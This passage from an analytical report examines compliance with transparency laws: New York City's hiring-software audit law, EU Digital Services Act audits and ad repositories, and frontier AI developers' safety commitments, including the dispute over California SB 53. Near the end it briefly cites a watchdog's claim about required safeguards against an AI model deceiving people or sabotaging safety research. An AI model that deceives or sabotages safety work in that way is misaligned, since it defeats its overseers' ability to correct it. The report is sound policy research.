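DCWP did not routinely check the dates of audits, either. If an employer posted an audit in 2023 and never repeated it, the agency would probably not have noticed, so its records cannot show whether compliance faded after the first year.

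The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Without searching for violations itself, it had little basis for judging how common they were. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling, technical help with reviews and monitoring of the yearly deadline. But it declined to examine why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

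Sources disagree on whether DCWP may search for them. *Null Compliance* interprets the law as giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The answer depends partly on what the agency needs to know. It can read a company's website without any special power, as it did in its own review of 32 companies, but it would need internal records or interviews to establish how much weight an employer gives a score.

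Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that DCWP was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The agency had held round-table discussions and sent information to business and community groups, and she said it would keep putting education first. Education could help employers that do not know about the law, but it gives no new reason to comply to those that know about it and expect no penalty.

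### The city's actions in 2026

DCWP has since become a more aggressive agency. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani at the start of 2026. His *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), given to the City Council in March, reported an authorised staff of 484. In May he told the council that the figure had risen to 561, the highest in the agency's history. Over the same period, the number of people working there fell from 425 to 409, so most of the extra enforcement capacity was not yet in place.

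Levine's two statements list settlements and lawsuits over delivery workers' pay, work schedules, storage rentals, solar panels and restaurant fees. Neither mentions Local Law 144. He told the council in May that the first of the new posts would go to carrying out major new laws, which suggests the hiring law was not an early priority. However, the lists cover only selected cases, so they do not rule out less public work on hiring tools.

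By autumn, AI had moved higher on the agenda. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine had set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, and noted that DCWP had created a research and analytics division for complex investigations. This advice shows how a change of leadership can make companies think punishment is more likely before the agency has fined anyone under a particular law, although a law firm has an interest in making regulators sound formidable.

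New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within DCWP with its own complaints website. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. The website would make complaining easier for people who know that software was used to assess them, but many applicants don't know.

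A broader proposal would let individuals sue over unfair business practices without waiting for the agency to act, and would let non-profit groups sue on behalf of the public (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue*, 2026). The examples in the announcement include landlords, lenders and for-profit schools, so the bill's value for job applicants is uncertain. The bill was still pending in mid-November.

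### Why so few employers post audits

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which probably explains much of the low count. An employer can keep using a tool and avoid the audit by having recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. This is legal if recruiters really do consider other evidence, but if they nearly always follow the score, the employer has changed little more than how it describes the tool's role. *Null Compliance* predicts that many employers and their lawyers would look for ways like this to avoid the audit, but it has no data on how many did.

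Weak checking is a better explanation for the faults in the audits that employers did publish. Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them cannot explain these faults, because the employers that published audits had apparently accepted that it covered them, or had chosen to act as if it did. The Comptroller still found at least 17 potential problems among 32 companies.

Reliance on complaints makes such checking unlikely. To make a useful complaint, an applicant has to know that software assessed the application, that the employer gave the result decisive weight, and that a required audit or notice is missing. The notice is supposed to tell applicants about the software, so an employer that breaks the law by not sending one also hides information that might prompt a complaint. One would therefore expect a number as low as the two complaints received in two years whether violations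 were rare or common.

The expected penalty was therefore very small. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the full $547,500 for a year of violations would amount to about $550, probably less than the cost of an audit. But enforcement by complaint cannot be the whole explanation, because some employers published audits when they had little reason to fear a fine. They may have wanted to reassure applicants, or their vendors may have supplied an audit that cost little to post.

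The third explanation is that lawyers consider a bad audit riskier than a missing one. *Null Compliance* gives the reasoning. The EEOC normally learns about a hiring tool only when someone complains, so a published audit could give the agency or a private lawyer evidence that would otherwise stay inside the company. A discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fine, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish unfavourable results.

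Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports collected for *Null Compliance* were above 0.8, as one would expect if employers with worse results kept them private. But vendors also design their products to meet the four-fifths rule, and auditors may choose data that make a tool look good, so the high ratios could have any of these causes.

Published legal advice gives this explanation only limited support. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential, so that employers can fix problems before a regulator finds them. The firm treats audits as a possible source of liability, but it also tells employers without an audit to get a compliant one and publish the results. This advice dates from January 2026, after the Comptroller's criticism, and lawyers may have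 told clients something different in private in 2023.

The three explanations can work together. A company worried about a discrimination case has a reason not to publish. It also has a defence because it controls how it describes the software, and a regulator that waits for complaints is unlikely to test that defence. The evidence is strongest for weak enforcement, because the Comptroller examined it directly. The evidence for fear of lawsuits is mostly an argument about incentives.

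DCWP could learn more by asking a random sample of employers which hiring tools they use, how much weight they give them and whether they hold unpublished audits. If few employers used a covered tool, the low count would be less alarming. If many held audits they had not posted, fear of liability would look like a more important reason for not posting. The city could also require employers that use hiring software but consider themselves exempt to file a short explanation each year. Employers that now avoid the law by staying silent would have to give their reasons, and DCWP could check a sample of these explanations against employers' records.

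## Transparency duties and yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Large online platforms in the EU choose and pay their own auditors, as New York's employers do, but they cannot avoid the audit by deciding that the law does not cover them. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Twenty-five of them had to undergo a yearly audit by 2025. The list is public, so compliance is easier to count than in New York.

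The auditors' opinions improved between the first round of audits in 2024 and the second in 2025. Outside researchers who tested compliance with some of the same duties found large gaps in what platforms disclose.

### What platforms must disclose

The DSA contains dozens of obligations. Five matter most here:

- **Moderation data.** A platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons and file a copy, without personal data, in the Commission's public Transparency Database. Twice a year it must also publish a transparency report with totals.
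- **Ad explanations.** Each advertisement must come with "meaningful information" about the main reasons why this user is seeing it.
- **An ad repository.** The platform must keep a public, searchable archive of its ads for at least a year after they last ran. Each entry must name the advertiser and the main criteria used to target or exclude groups of people.
- **Access for researchers.** Eligible researchers may use data that are public on the platform. Since October 2025, a further set of rules has governed how vetted researchers apply for data to study wider risks to society.
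- **A yearly audit.** An independent auditor checks these duties and others, such as the yearly assessment of the risks that the service creates. The platform must publish the report.

The Commission enforces the rules for the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Most of these disclosures are public, but their omissions are hard to notice. An entry in an ad repository looks complete to anyone who does not know how the advertiser targeted the ad. Researchers need a second record for comparison, such as the explanation the platform gave to someone who saw the ad.

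### Two rounds of audits

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 audit reports that platforms published in late 2025 with the 19 from the year before. Auditors give an opinion on each obligation and then an overall opinion. For individual obligations, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. Yet 83% of the overall opinions were negative, compared with 84% a year earlier.

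Both results can be true because one failure is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor checks a platform on 80 obligations. About nine would receive a negative opinion at the 2024 rate and about five at the 2025 rate, but the platform would fail overall in both years. The overall opinion therefore does not show gradual progress. An average over single obligations does, but it gives a contact form that is hard to find the same weight as an incomplete ad repository.

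The four platforms that were new in 2025 cannot explain the fall in negative opinions. Even if none of them had received a negative opinion, the rate among the other 19 would have been only about 7%, assuming each platform had a similar number of obligations.

More seriously, the percentages appear to leave out obligations on which the auditors reached no conclusion. Auditors often declined to judge matters that the Commission was investigating, so Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a breach, so these omissions probably make the compliance rate look better than it is. Two platforms designated in 2024, the online marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025 and are missing from the comparison.

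The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Negative opinions about manipulative design fell from roughly 26% to 5%, and those about recommender systems disappeared. But negative opinions about how platforms tell people the outcome of their content reports rose from 15% to 43%, and those about the treatment of "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose reports platforms must handle first, rose from zero to 23%.

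Wikipedia went from being the only platform without a negative opinion to having the highest share of them. Part of this change may come from the counting method. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

The accountancy firm KPMG sells DSA compliance services and audited TikTok in the first round, so it has an interest in presenting the audits as useful. But anyone can check its figures against the public reports, and it also reports unflattering results. For example, it reports that platforms had made short-term corrections to their content moderation, but that there was little evidence these worked in the long run.

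### What the ad repositories leave out

*A Year Under the DSA*, by Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, compares what platforms told users about ads with what they disclosed in public ad repositories. The data came from Who Targets Me, a browser extension whose users agree to share the ads they see and the explanations attached to them. The researchers randomly sampled 3,500 explanations each from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, all shown to people in Germany between September 2024 and March 2025, then looked for the same ads in the repositories.

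Google's repository, which covers YouTube, lists only broad categories such as "topics of interest", without naming the topics. The researchers could match only 189 ads. Of the 79 explanations that mentioned a user's interests or activity, 42% had no corresponding category in the repository. The repository also omitted every mention of lookalike targeting, which aims an ad at people who resemble an advertiser's customers. In all, 46.5% of the targeting details that users had seen were missing.

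X publishes more detail, but as an unlabelled list in which "computer games" might be an interest, a topic or a keyword. Among 1,458 matched ads, 28.9% of the details were missing from the repository. It left out 93% of the cases in which an advertiser had supplied its own list of people to reach, and 99% of the cases of lookalike targeting. Existing entries could also differ from the explanation X gave the user. For example, X might tell a user that an ad was for people interested in data centres while the repository listed laptops and desktop computers.

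Meta's repository gives only age, gender and location. Age and gender always agreed with what users had seen, and the location was sometimes more precise. But none of the 422 explanations based on interests or activity had a counterpart in the repository. Across 580 matched ads, about 28% of the details were missing, by the method used for Google and X. The researchers also searched for 351 Facebook ads by identification number and could not find 48% of them, although a year had not yet passed. On Instagram, 9% were missing.

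They also bought an ad on YouTube in France, targeted it only by location and let Google's software choose the audience. The repository listed location, demographic information and "contextual signals", and presented all three as the advertiser's choices. Google's software may have added the other two, or the entry may have been wrong. In either case, a regulator investigating a discriminatory ad could blame the advertiser for a decision the advertiser had not made.

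The matched ads may not be typical, especially on Google, where they made up only about 5% of the sample. The law also requires platforms to disclose only the main targeting criteria, so a missing detail does not prove a violation. This defence is weakest where the repository has no field for a whole kind of targeting. Google's repository, for example, has nowhere to record lookalike targeting, even when an advertiser relies mainly on it.

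### Facebook's explanations from 2017 to 2025

Benzaamia and colleagues analysed 38,011 of Facebook's ad explanations, collected between September 2017 and March 2025. Until 2019 the explanations were simple and specific, for example that an advertiser wanted to reach people aged 25 to 40 living in Berlin. Later ones covered more kinds of targeting, including a person's employer or the videos they had watched, but were vaguer about where the data came from.

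In 2023, around the time the DSA took effect for the largest platforms, Facebook began to separate the advertiser's choices from Meta's own inferences, which made it clearer who was responsible for the targeting. But it also removed details such as employer and education, and stopped stating the source of the data. Facebook's compliance would therefore appear to improve if measured by attribution, but decline if measured by detail.

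The loss of detail may have causes other than Meta losing interest in the rule. Software now makes many choices that advertisers used to make, so there may be fewer specific criteria to report. The data collection also had gaps when Facebook changed its interface. Still, a user who is told that an ad relates to their interest in travel learns little about what Meta knows or how to change it.

### Checking moderation reports against the database

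Platforms laid out their transparency reports in different ways until mid-2025, when the Commission introduced common templates. The first reports to use the templates cover the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight social media platforms' reports for that period with the 630 million statements of reasons that the same platforms had filed in the Transparency Database. Both records describe the same decisions, so the totals should roughly agree.

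Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest reported roughly as many actions taken on their own initiative as the database contained. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions against users' content under its own rules, while the database contained 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million but filed 0.7 million in the database. For actions that followed an outside notice of illegal content, Snapchat reported 2,961, while the database contained 1.76 million.

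Some platforms also filed late, although the law requires them to file "without undue delay". X filed almost nothing during the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 31 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of nearly 18 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the day of the decision, which suggests prompt filing is feasible.

Other figures are hard to believe. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Google says that the guidance is imprecise and that protecting privacy makes it harder to recognise one person on several devices, but the figures cover signed-in users. YouTube also reported that the recall of its automated systems, meaning the share of violating items they catch, was 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads. It probably calculated the two figures in different ways.

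A mismatch between a platform's moderation records shows that at least one is incomplete or that the platform counted differently in each. It leaves open which number is right and whether the platform removed the right posts, so nobody can use these records to judge moderation until the platforms explain the differences.

| Duty | Auditors' opinions in 2025 | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a public ad repository | Positive, sometimes with comments, for all but two platforms, according to KPMG | Google, X and Meta left out whole kinds of targeting for most or all ads, as Benzaamia and colleagues found |
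| File moderation decisions in the database | Negative opinions fell from about 26% to 14% | Trujillo and colleagues found long gaps at X and TikTok |
| Report user numbers | Mostly positive | YouTube's Dutch users outnumber the Dutch |
| Give researchers access to data | No negative opinions | The Commission fined X partly for restricting access |

The ads that Benzaamia and colleagues studied ran during the second audit year, but the new moderation reports cover the months after that year. Some of the problems in the second row may therefore have started after the auditors finished.

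### Documents and behaviour

Differences in method explain much of the rest. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed an international standard with roots in financial auditing. They inspected documents and settings, interviewed managers, and watched or repeated procedures. These methods work well for a company's accounts, where a control that functions today will function tomorrow unless somebody changes it. A recommender system keeps learning from its users, so a check on one day is weaker evidence of how it behaves during the rest of the year.

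The DSA requires platforms that offer several ways of ranking content to let users choose between them. At YouTube, the accountancy firm EY compared the recommendations before and after it changed the ranking setting. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the setting was available and easy to find. At TikTok, KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the year.

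TikTok tended to receive negative conclusions where its auditors admitted limits on what they could establish, while other platforms received positive conclusions on evidence that was no stronger. The share of positive audit opinions is therefore an unreliable measure of compliance. It could rise because platforms improve, but also because auditors choose easier tests or say less about what they could not establish.

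The audits also differed on the ban on showing minors ads based on profiling. The ban applies when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages. Under-age Australians often kept accounts that listed them as 16 or older, so a test based on stated age could miss many of the children the rule protects.

DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that, on risks to society, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. In the second round, auditors gave about half of the platforms an opinion on vetted researchers' access to data, but no researcher had yet applied, so the auditors could examine only unused procedures.

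Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms' behaviour directly. To check compliance with the ban on profiling minors, an auditor could create automated accounts that differ only in age, some set to 14–17 and others to 18–25. The accounts would watch videos on the same topics for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the younger accounts saw as many ads matched to their interests as the older ones, the platform would probably be profiling minors.

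Tests with automated accounts have drawbacks. The accounts do not behave like real teenagers, the software has to be adapted to each platform, and other researchers often struggle to reproduce the results. Solarova and colleagues do this kind of research, so they have a professional interest in its wider use. The published audit reports omit confidential annexes, where auditors may have described more thorough tests, but other people can check only the public descriptions.

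An auditor could check ad repositories much better than Benzaamia's team did, with little extra effort. The auditor could draw 1,000 random ads from the platform's internal delivery records and look up each one in the public repository. This would not require volunteers with a browser extension or guesses about which entry matched which ad.

Platforms choose and pay their auditors, which could make the auditors lenient, and the Gujarat experiment showed how badly this arrangement can work. Yet the platforms' auditors gave most of their clients a negative overall opinion, so they are clearly not inventing good results for every client. If payment influences them, it may do so through the choice of method. A platform has little reason to hire a firm that offers to buy test ads when another will check that a written procedure exists. No study has tested this explanation on DSA audits.

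### X's audit and X's fine

In the 2024 audits, X was the only company to receive negative opinions on how it assessed and reduced risks to society. A year later, its auditors gave no negative opinions on individual obligations, but their overall opinion was still negative because the Commission had so many investigations open. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X.

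The decision covered three violations. X's blue check marks were deceptive, its ad repository lacked essential information and was hard to use, and it restricted researchers' access to public data. European Interest's *Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission thought the repository's defects made it harder for researchers to identify scams. According to EU Reporter, the Commission considered the nature of the violations, how seriously they affected users and how long they had lasted when setting the fine.

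The auditors may have declined to give an opinion on the disputed obligations, as auditors of other social media platforms did, rather than approved what the Commission condemned. But X can hardly argue that it had fixed its repository by the second audit, because Benzaamia and colleagues found gaps that date from that audit year. A reader who looked only for negative opinions would have missed these gaps.

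X had 90 working days to propose a plan for the repository and for researchers' access. National regulators, who advise the Commission through the Board for Digital Services, then had to assess it. After discussions with X, the Commission extended the regulators' deadline to mid-June 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *X sees delay to deadline for EU regulators' opinion*). The regulators concluded that the plan was partly adequate but insufficient as a whole, mainly because of its arrangements for auditing the changes.

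The Commission accepted the plan in July anyway, after clarifying several points. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve the repository's search function, add information about ads and let researchers retrieve data automatically. It will also process researchers' applications faster, give them data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers from collecting public data with their own software. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) adds that X will be under enhanced supervision during this period.

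X has until January 2027 to make these changes, and must then submit an external audit of them. That audit, the part of the plan that national regulators trusted least, will therefore provide the first evidence of whether the fine worked. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, so if X meets the deadline, repairing a public database will have taken at least three years. X is also challenging the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has announced it will join the case on X's side.

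### What changed after other Commission decisions

By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information, and 15 of these had led to investigations. Platforms changed fastest when the Commission objected to one specific feature. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from its Lite app, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive personal data. Outsiders can easily check changes like these, and reversing them would attract attention.

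TikTok also avoided a fine over its ad repository. After the Commission published preliminary objections in May 2025, the company made binding commitments that addressed all of them. It promised to show each ad as users see it, including the links, and to update the repository faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. These commitments don't establish that the repository is complete. Checking that would require comparing its entries with ads that people saw on TikTok, a platform that Benzaamia and colleagues did not cover.

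In 2026 the Commission paid more attention to the quality of platforms' risk assessments. It fined Temu €200 million for relying on general information about online shopping instead of studying its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes similar objections to Meta's assessment of how many children under 13 use Facebook and Instagram. These actions challenge audits that focus on procedure, because a platform can complete a risk assessment on time and still be in breach if it ignores good evidence.

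The Commission also opened an investigation into how X had assessed the risks of its AI tool, Grok (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). In November 2026, the Commission told TikTok to change its main video feed because of what Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) calls a rabbit-hole effect. This, too, was a preliminary finding, as the European Commission (2026) noted later that month, so TikTok was not yet under a final order.

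On 3 December the Commission reached a preliminary finding about fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk in its yearly reports, but the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over the first four of them, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta's alleged failings include a lack of adequate ways to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission is right, counting published risk reports would show full formal compliance every year, even though users remained about as exposed to scams as before.

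It is unclear whether any of these decisions changed how other platforms behave, as fines did among French websites and American paper mills. X's fine gave Google and Meta a reason to check their own repositories. The data from Benzaamia and colleagues end in March 2025, nine months before the fine, so they would make a good baseline. If a repeat of the comparison found fewer omissions at Google and Meta, that would suggest they had learned from the case, though new guidance or better software could also explain the drop.

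### Is reporting still maturing?

Defenders of the system can argue that outside researchers are finding the faults of a new system, and that the fall in negative audit opinions is the start of a slow rise in compliance. The first audits examined duties that had applied for less than a year, and neither platforms nor auditors had much experience. Common templates for moderation reports came only in July 2025, and the new rules on access for vetted researchers came in October.

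Part of this is well supported. Several platforms introduced required features only midway through an audit year, so a later audit would find more of them in place. The common templates also let Trujillo and colleagues use software to compare the reports with the database for the first time, which makes errors easier to find and correct. Some of those errors look like simple mistakes. For example, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported the accuracy of their automated moderation by country when the template asked for it by language.

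Inexperience is a weaker explanation for faults that persisted after earlier criticism. Researchers had noticed that X labelled nearly all its moderation decisions as made without automation, even though it made many of them almost instantly. X was still labelling them this way in late 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Earlier studies had pointed out this inconsistency too.

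Meta is also unlikely to publish more than age, gender and location just because its staff gain experience. It already has more information, since it shows users more in its explanations. Leaving this out of the repository may be a legal or commercial decision, and Meta would need a reason to change it. The incomplete repository resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman described among employers, although it is still more useful to researchers than having no repository.

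The next few reports should help show whether the faults come mainly from inexperience or from incentives. If inexperience is the main cause, formatting errors, late filings and mismatched totals should become rarer without new fines. If incentives matter more, platforms should correct the faults they have little to lose by fixing and keep those that protect their advertising business or hide embarrassing numbers. To tell the difference, researchers would need to run the same checks on the same platforms each year, and those checks would need to cover the obligations on which auditors declined to give an opinion.

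## What frontier AI developers have published and promised since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, has scored AI companies' public disclosures three times since 2023, although the team changed most of the questions before the third round. Its scores are the closest available record of how compliance has changed over time among *frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies had only voluntary promises to keep until binding duties began in the EU in August 2025 and in California in January 2026.

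### Promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let anyone who stole them run it.

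Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

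A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of action, though the company may have acted without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some signatories trained few models of their own, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The original July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could sign it and have no obligations until it built such a model.

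The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The 53% therefore cannot show whether the promises changed anything, or whether companies did more in 2023 than in 2024. One sign of later improvement comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which found that eight of 13 companies described how they protect their model weights. The eight included IBM, which had scored zero on this commitment in the earlier study. However, only six companies appear in both studies, and some disclosed the information because the Index team asked for it, which suggests that some of the earlier non-disclosure happened because nobody had asked.

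### The Seoul safety frameworks

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others signed later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that the companies had to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

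Anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a given date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the French summit opened in February 2025. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took six.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. By then 20 had signed the promise, so 60% had passed the easiest test, publishing a framework at all. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test just after the deadline and reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

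Some of the frameworks that came out around the deadline also let the company abandon its limits if competitors did worse. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that pausing while competitors went ahead would not make anyone safer.

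If only the most careful company keeps its promise, it may lose the market to less careful ones. The Seoul signatories made their promises together, which was supposed to reduce this problem. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the dates when several companies last updated their frameworks, but a count of published frameworks doesn't change when a company weakens one.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

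The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information the company discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. For the first edition, in October 2023, the team searched public sources for this information. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranks Meta's Llama 2 first and Amazon's Titan Text last, with 12 points. In 2024 the team instead asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

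| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Average of the six companies scored every time | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all nine companies above | – | 55 | 49 |
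| Average of every company in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Most of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from a change in the sample. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by about six points on average. Five others, which had averaged about 63, dropped out, and their replacements, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22.

Changes to the indicators may account for some of the remaining six points. Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and nine were unchanged. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. For example, companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and can earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the missing information.

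Only seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, half as many as the year before, so the team compiled the other six. Those six scored about half as much on average. The change in who wrote the reports probably explains part of Mistral's 37-point fall, since Mistral wrote its own in 2024 but not in 2025. It cannot explain the falls at Meta and OpenAI, which wrote their own reports both times.

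Wan and colleagues compared what companies disclosed on the same subjects in different years, to separate real declines in disclosure from changes in scoring. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta listed the kinds of harmful content it trained Llama 2 to avoid, but published no such list for Llama 4. Anyone could download Mistral's main model in 2024, but its main model in 2025 was closed.

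These are real losses of information, but the researchers chose them as examples, so they do not show how fast disclosure declined. Comparing each company's scores across all three years on the nine unchanged indicators would be a better measure, although nine is a small number. On the available evidence, Meta and OpenAI became less open, IBM and Writer became much more open, and Google ended about where it began.

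### Missing reports and the reasons companies give

Some developers also released models before, or without, the usual safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Meta released Llama 4 the same month and never published a technical report for it. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

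Google's and OpenAI's explanations may both be accurate, but the companies are in a similar position to New York employers, who decide for themselves whether the hiring-software law covers them. A developer that decides what counts as a release or a frontier model can keep its promise as worded and still publish nothing when people start using a new product.

In the 2025 Index, companies mostly cited competition and security as reasons for not disclosing information. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators by saying the information was proprietary. Google argued more specifically that details of training data could help someone poison the data, and that figures on computing power, combined with other disclosures, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

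These reasons are plausible for training data and computing power, which most companies keep secret. IBM and Writer disclose much more, but they sell mainly to businesses, which may demand this information before they buy. IBM and Writer may also have less to lose from disclosure than a company competing to build the most capable model.

Trade secrets are a weaker explanation for other gaps. In its safety report for GPT-4, OpenAI described how it used reviewers and automated systems to catch misuse, and when it would warn or ban a user. It disclosed far less about enforcement in the corresponding report for o3, its main model in the 2025 Index. A general account that was safe to publish for GPT-4 seems unlikely to help a competitor two years later.

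### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties from January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review. They must also publish a transparency report for a new model, although a model card can meet this requirement.

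All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above that threshold.

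The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its own framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

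OpenAI admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics answered that a company should fix its rules before a release that depends on them, and one lawyer who had read the documents did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI broke the law.

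As this dispute shows, SB 53 is unusual in letting a company write much of the rule it must obey and change that rule later. A precise, demanding framework gives a prosecutor more grounds for a case than a vague one, so companies have a legal reason to promise less. The compliance rate under SB 53 could then rise because the frameworks have become easier to follow.

### An incident the law did not cover

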